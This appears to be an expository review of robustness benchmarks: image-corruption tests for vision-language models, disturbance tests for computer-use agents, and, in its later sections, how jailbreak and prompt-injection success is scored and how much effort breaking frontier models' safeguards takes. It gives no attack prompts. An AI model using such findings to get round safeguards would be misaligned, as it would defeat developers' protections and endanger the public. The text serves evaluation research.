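A vision-language model receives a picture and a written question and replies in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) damaged the pictures in 49 ways. Forty-two of these, such as noise and fog, come in three severities. The other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. The paper tested 11 models and compared nine of them in its main results. The questions came from two existing tests, MMBench, which depends heavily on the pictures, and MMMU-Pro, where models can answer more of the questions from the text alone.

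The paper reports mCE, with the model that does worst on undamaged pictures in AlexNet's place, and adds two measures of bad cases. The worst-case drop is the most accuracy that a model loses in any of the 133 settings *c*:

$$\max_{c}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{acc}_{c}\big)$$

The severe-failure rate is the share of settings in which a model's accuracy falls by more than a tenth from its level on undamaged pictures. The table shows the results on MMBench. The third column, calculated from the second, gives each model's error on undamaged pictures as a percentage of Gemma's.

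| Model | Accuracy, undamaged | Relative error, undamaged | mCE | Worst-case drop (points) | Severe-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 63 | 62.9 | 29.4 | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 67 | 70.8 | 30.2 | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 79 | 77.5 | 26.3 | 3.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 79 | 78.2 | 33.9 | 4.5% |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 78 | 79.2 | 33.1 | 4.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 74 | 81.2 | 31.7 | 8.3% |
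| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 91 | 92.0 | 29.4 | 9.0% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 93 | 98.3 | 30.5 | 9.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 100 | 100.0 | 32.1 | 8.3% |

The third and fourth columns are nearly the same. They differ by less than 1.5 points for five of the eight models compared with Gemma, and by about seven at most. Most of the damage hardly affects these models, so most of the average comes from mistakes they would make anyway, and mCE on this test measures little besides accuracy on ordinary pictures.

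Every model loses at least 26 points in its worst setting, usually a strong elastic distortion or a resampling of the image's pixels. Ranking the models by this worst-case drop gives a different order than ranking them by mCE. Molmo2-8B is fourth by mCE but has the largest drop, while InternVL3.5-14B is seventh by mCE but ties for the second-smallest drop. Exact ranks mean little, since the test used only 869 MMBench questions and chance moves each accuracy by more than a point.

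Severity was also a poor guide to difficulty. A mild glass blur lowered the models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while a severe darkening lowered them by 1.6. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, and mirroring them left to right by 6.9. Some of the drop from mirroring may be unfair to the models, because mirroring changes the right answer to any question about left and right, and the benchmark kept the original answers.

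On MMMU-Pro, a model can look robust because it barely uses the pictures. The pictures raised accuracy by only 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. Qwen3-VL-4B, which gained just 7.1 points from the pictures, did slightly better on average when they were damaged. Saxena and colleagues therefore also divide each drop in accuracy by the model's gain from having the picture. The severe-failure rate again showed a difference that mCE did not. Gemma and Molmo2-8B had almost equal mCEs, 101.1 and 100, but Gemma failed severely in 36 settings and Molmo2-8B in seven.

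Saxena and colleagues recommend the worst-case measures for judging the risk of using a model and mCE for ranking models by robustness. Their mCE ranking is so close to a ranking by ordinary accuracy that the benchmark's other columns are more useful.

Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, also use mCE but have a language model choose suitable corruptions for each use, such as clouds for satellite images. This partly answers the old objection that no single list of corruptions suits everyone.

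### Agents and pop-ups

A computer-use agent carries out a task by looking at screenshots and operating the mouse and keyboard. OSWorld has 369 such tasks, which agents perform on a simulated computer. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeats each one under nine kinds of disturbance, for a total of 3,321. The disturbances include pop-ups, a changed screen resolution, a stray click, a lost network connection and a login prompt.

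Like Hendrycks and Dietterich in 2019, the paper defines corruption robustness as an average over corruptions. Its formula for adversarial robustness is also an average, taken over a set of risky tasks, whereas the 2019 paper used a minimum.

The best existing agent they tested, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.21% of tasks without disturbances. Its published average of 18.74% includes this undisturbed run; the average over the nine disturbances alone is 18.13%. It completed 10.28% of tasks with pop-ups and 10.48% with login demands. An older agent from the same family, UI-TARS-7B-DPO, had a lower average (13.14%) but completed more tasks with pop-ups (13.09%).

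Sun and colleagues also built their own agent, which raised the average success rate by 4.15 points to 22.89% and the lowest result by 2.25 points. It doubled the success rate with pop-ups to 21.51% but barely improved it under a changed resolution, from 11.69% to 12.53%. They had trained the agent on 128 tasks drawn from AgentHijack, with the benchmark's kinds of disturbance, a practice that ImageNet-C's designers had discouraged.

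All the existing models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do much better. The scoring rule would still check only whether the computer ends up in the desired state, so an agent that gives up when a pop-up appears would get the same zero as one that clicks on it and deletes a file.

### Four signals in one index

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, combine several kinds of damage into a single score. They gave seven vision-language models chemistry and mathematics questions whose pictures they had blurred, faded, cropped or rotated, each at four levels. Their Robustness Corruption Index (RCI), where lower is better, is by default

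$$\mathrm{RCI} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(D_{\text{acc}} + D_{\text{cal}} + D_{\text{ent}} + D_{\text{fail}}\big)$$

The first term is the share of original accuracy that a model loses. The second is the change in how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and the third is the loss of variety in its answers. The fourth measures how serious its new mistakes are. If a model provides no confidence figures, the index averages the other three terms.

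Rehman and Shafique tried other weights and found that the scores hardly changed, with correlations of about 0.95 to 0.99. The larger problem is that a model that loses no accuracy can get a worse RCI than one that does. On one set of chemistry questions, LLaVA-NeXT had an accuracy of 39.36% on both damaged and undamaged inputs, and an RCI of 0.182. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 85.11% to 80.25%, but its RCI was better, at 0.100.

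On MMJEE, a harder set of chemistry questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got none of the undamaged questions right, yet its average RCI of 0.298 was better than the 0.312 of GPT-4.1, which got 21.74% right. The first term of the index divides by the original accuracy, so it has no meaningful value for a model that starts at zero. The zero is also odd, because Claude Opus 4.7 scored 13.59% when parts of the pictures were missing. Rehman and Shafique got the same zero in repeated runs and do not settle on a cause.

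They also publish each model's highest RCI, but using the worst case does not fix the flaw in the measure. On MMJEE, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest maximum RCI of the seven models, so it would rank as the most robust in the worst case even though it answered no undamaged questions correctly.

### Scoring refusals

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help with making weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round the refusal. Benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, provide standard lists of harmful requests and rules for scoring the replies. The usual score is the attack success rate. In the form that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe, it is

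$$\mathrm{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\, \max_{t \le K}\, J(q_i, y_{it})$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is one of *n* harmful requests, *y<sub>it</sub>* is the model's reply on attempt *t*, and *K* is the number of attempts allowed. The judge *J*, often another language model, gives 1 if the reply counts as a success for the attacker and 0 otherwise. The formula resembles robust accuracy because it takes the worst reply to each request and then averages over requests, but it considers only the *K* replies that the testers collected.

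The choice of judge can determine the result. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 requests each. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases put one attack's success rate at 96.0%, the highest of the eight. A language model that also considered whether the reply was specific and convincing put it at 2.7%, the lowest. When the team read 50 of the replies, 31 merely restated the request. The study had no independent human labels, so neither figure has been shown to be exactly right, but the first is clearly far too high.

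The number of attempts matters as much. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of producing at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2, an old model, 50 unaltered requests 100 times each. It had refused all 50 in the main test, but this time the stricter judge counted at least one success for half of them. Some of these successes may be errors by the judge, since more replies give it more chances to be wrong.

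Some benchmarks average over attacks as well. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 264 harmful requests, first worded plainly and then rewritten with known kinds of attack. The researchers counted results for eleven attacks and kept the prompts secret, partly so that developers could not tune their models to them. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The difference of 7.57 points is the benchmark's "Resilience Gap".

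That average combines two very different groups. The three smallest models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies a mean gap close to zero for the other five. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or may refuse anything that looks like an attack. Judging errors could also explain the result, since the judges tended to mark safe replies as unsafe.

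Averaging over attacks has the same weakness here as in DEEPSEC. An average success rate of 9% could mean that one attack in eleven always works and the others never do. The benchmark's results by type of attack make this easier to spot. The benchmark also has 24 requests for each of eleven hazards, so its overall average gives defamation the same weight as indiscriminate weapons.

An average rate is reasonable when harm grows with the number of bad replies, as with insults to ordinary users, but much less suitable when one reply does most of the harm. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can keep trying, needs to get them only once, and can pass them on. The same applies to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page, when the agent can delete files or send money. After 6,000 attempts at prompt injection failed in one test,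 the software developer Willison (2026) still advised against using such agents where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Is the field making progress?

Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had broken many image defences, co-wrote *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They and their colleagues argue that researchers have not solved even the simple image problem, and that the problems researchers have moved on to are worse in three respects.

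Robustness is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but judging an attack on a chatbot requires deciding whether the output is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Attackers of image classifiers could also make only small changes that didn't alter the correct label. A chatbot should never produce certain content, whatever the prompt, so attackers may use nearly any prompt, and in some research they may even retrain the model. Some successful attacks are trivial, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text already in the prompt.

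Adversarial problems are also harder to solve for language models than for image models. Attackers can't adjust text in tiny steps, as they can pixels, and no formula measures how harmful a reply is. Rando and colleagues say this is why people still find stronger attacks than algorithms do. Defenders therefore can't easily train against the worst case. If nobody can specify which attacks are allowed, defenders also can't prove that a defence works against all of them, as they sometimes can for images.

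Evaluation is harder because language models serve as judges. An attacker may be able to fool the judge, and if a defence filters replies in much the same way as the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score while making the same mistakes. A model can also look safe by refusing everything, so testers have to measure its usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies often update their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to reproduce.

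The paper discusses four opposing views:

- **Researchers are finally studying the right problem.** They have replaced a toy problem with attackers who can write whatever they like, which is close to what Gilmer and colleagues had asked for in 2018. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating a real danger is valuable even when nobody can measure it precisely. For scientific understanding, they would rather have narrow, formal problems on which researchers can measure progress.
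- **Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks.** A model only has to avoid certain content, without also getting every picture right. They answer that there are many ways to express the same knowledge, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.
- **Layers of safeguards may reduce the risk enough.** They accept that these protect users, but warn that complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.
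- **Newer models are already harder to attack.** They reply that this may be true of the average case, while worst-case security has "barely improved".

The first reply involves a trade-off. A narrow formal problem is easier to score, but work on the image problem shows that researchers can raise such a score for years without making a deployed system clearly safer. As a modest remedy, Rando and colleagues ask researchers to state in each paper whether they aim at security or scientific understanding, and readers to judge the paper by that aim.

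There is good reason to distrust reported gains, since defences with good benchmark scores have often failed against adaptive attacks. Whether worst-case robustness has improved depends on how it is measured. Little has changed in whether any attack works, but some models now take much more effort to attack successfully.

### Counting attempts, hours and dollars

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that override those safeguards across a range of harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, they found one in every system they tested. But finding one for biological misuse took experts 40 times longer on one model than on another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose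 from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models.

This is real progress against attackers with limited time or skill, but hours are a rough measure because a better attacker than the testers might need fewer. Once somebody publishes a working attack, the next person may need only minutes. The 40-fold figure also compares just two models in one category of misuse.

AISI used the same approach on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. The Decoder reports that AISI researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

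Progress also varies between companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. The speaker attributes improvements mainly to effort and investment, and less to the models' general ability. This fits with *Safetywashing*, which found that more capable chat models did not do better on jailbreak tests.

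Anthropic has reported how the success rate of prompt-injection attacks grows with the number of attempts. The table below uses figures for two of its models, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat. The last column shows what the rate would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success rate | If attempts were independent |
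|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, external benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, external benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |

The measured rates are lower than the simple calculation predicts, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Testers therefore can't calculate the risk from repeated attempts using a single-attempt rate and have to measure it. Even so, if a company published only the 4.7%, readers would have little idea that a persistent attacker succeeds more often than not.

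Attack success also depends on the setting. The attack that reached 78.6% against Opus 4.6 when the model was using a screen, or 57.1% with safeguards, never succeeded in 200 attempts when the model was writing code in a restricted environment. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded in coding and about 31% in a browser, before safeguards. Averaging these two rates would give a poor estimate of the risk in either setting.

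Newer models have done much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's later card for Mythos 5.1 calls the model the company's most robust to date on an external prompt-injection benchmark. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would still be compatible with an attack success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

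OpenAI also reports how hard it has looked for failures. For GPT-5.6, it spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100 chip searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, in addition to tests by experts. This search makes an undiscovered weakness less likely, but it doesn't show how long an outsider would need to find one. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier tests no longer worked and ran new automated attacks. The new attacks are essential because a developer can fix every known jailbreak and still leave others open.

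In July 2026, FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted attempts to break them, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. In the post's subtitle, FAR.AI calls frontier AI "only as safe as its weakest model". An attacker who can use any of the four and doesn't care which can get that help for under $300, however secure the best two are.
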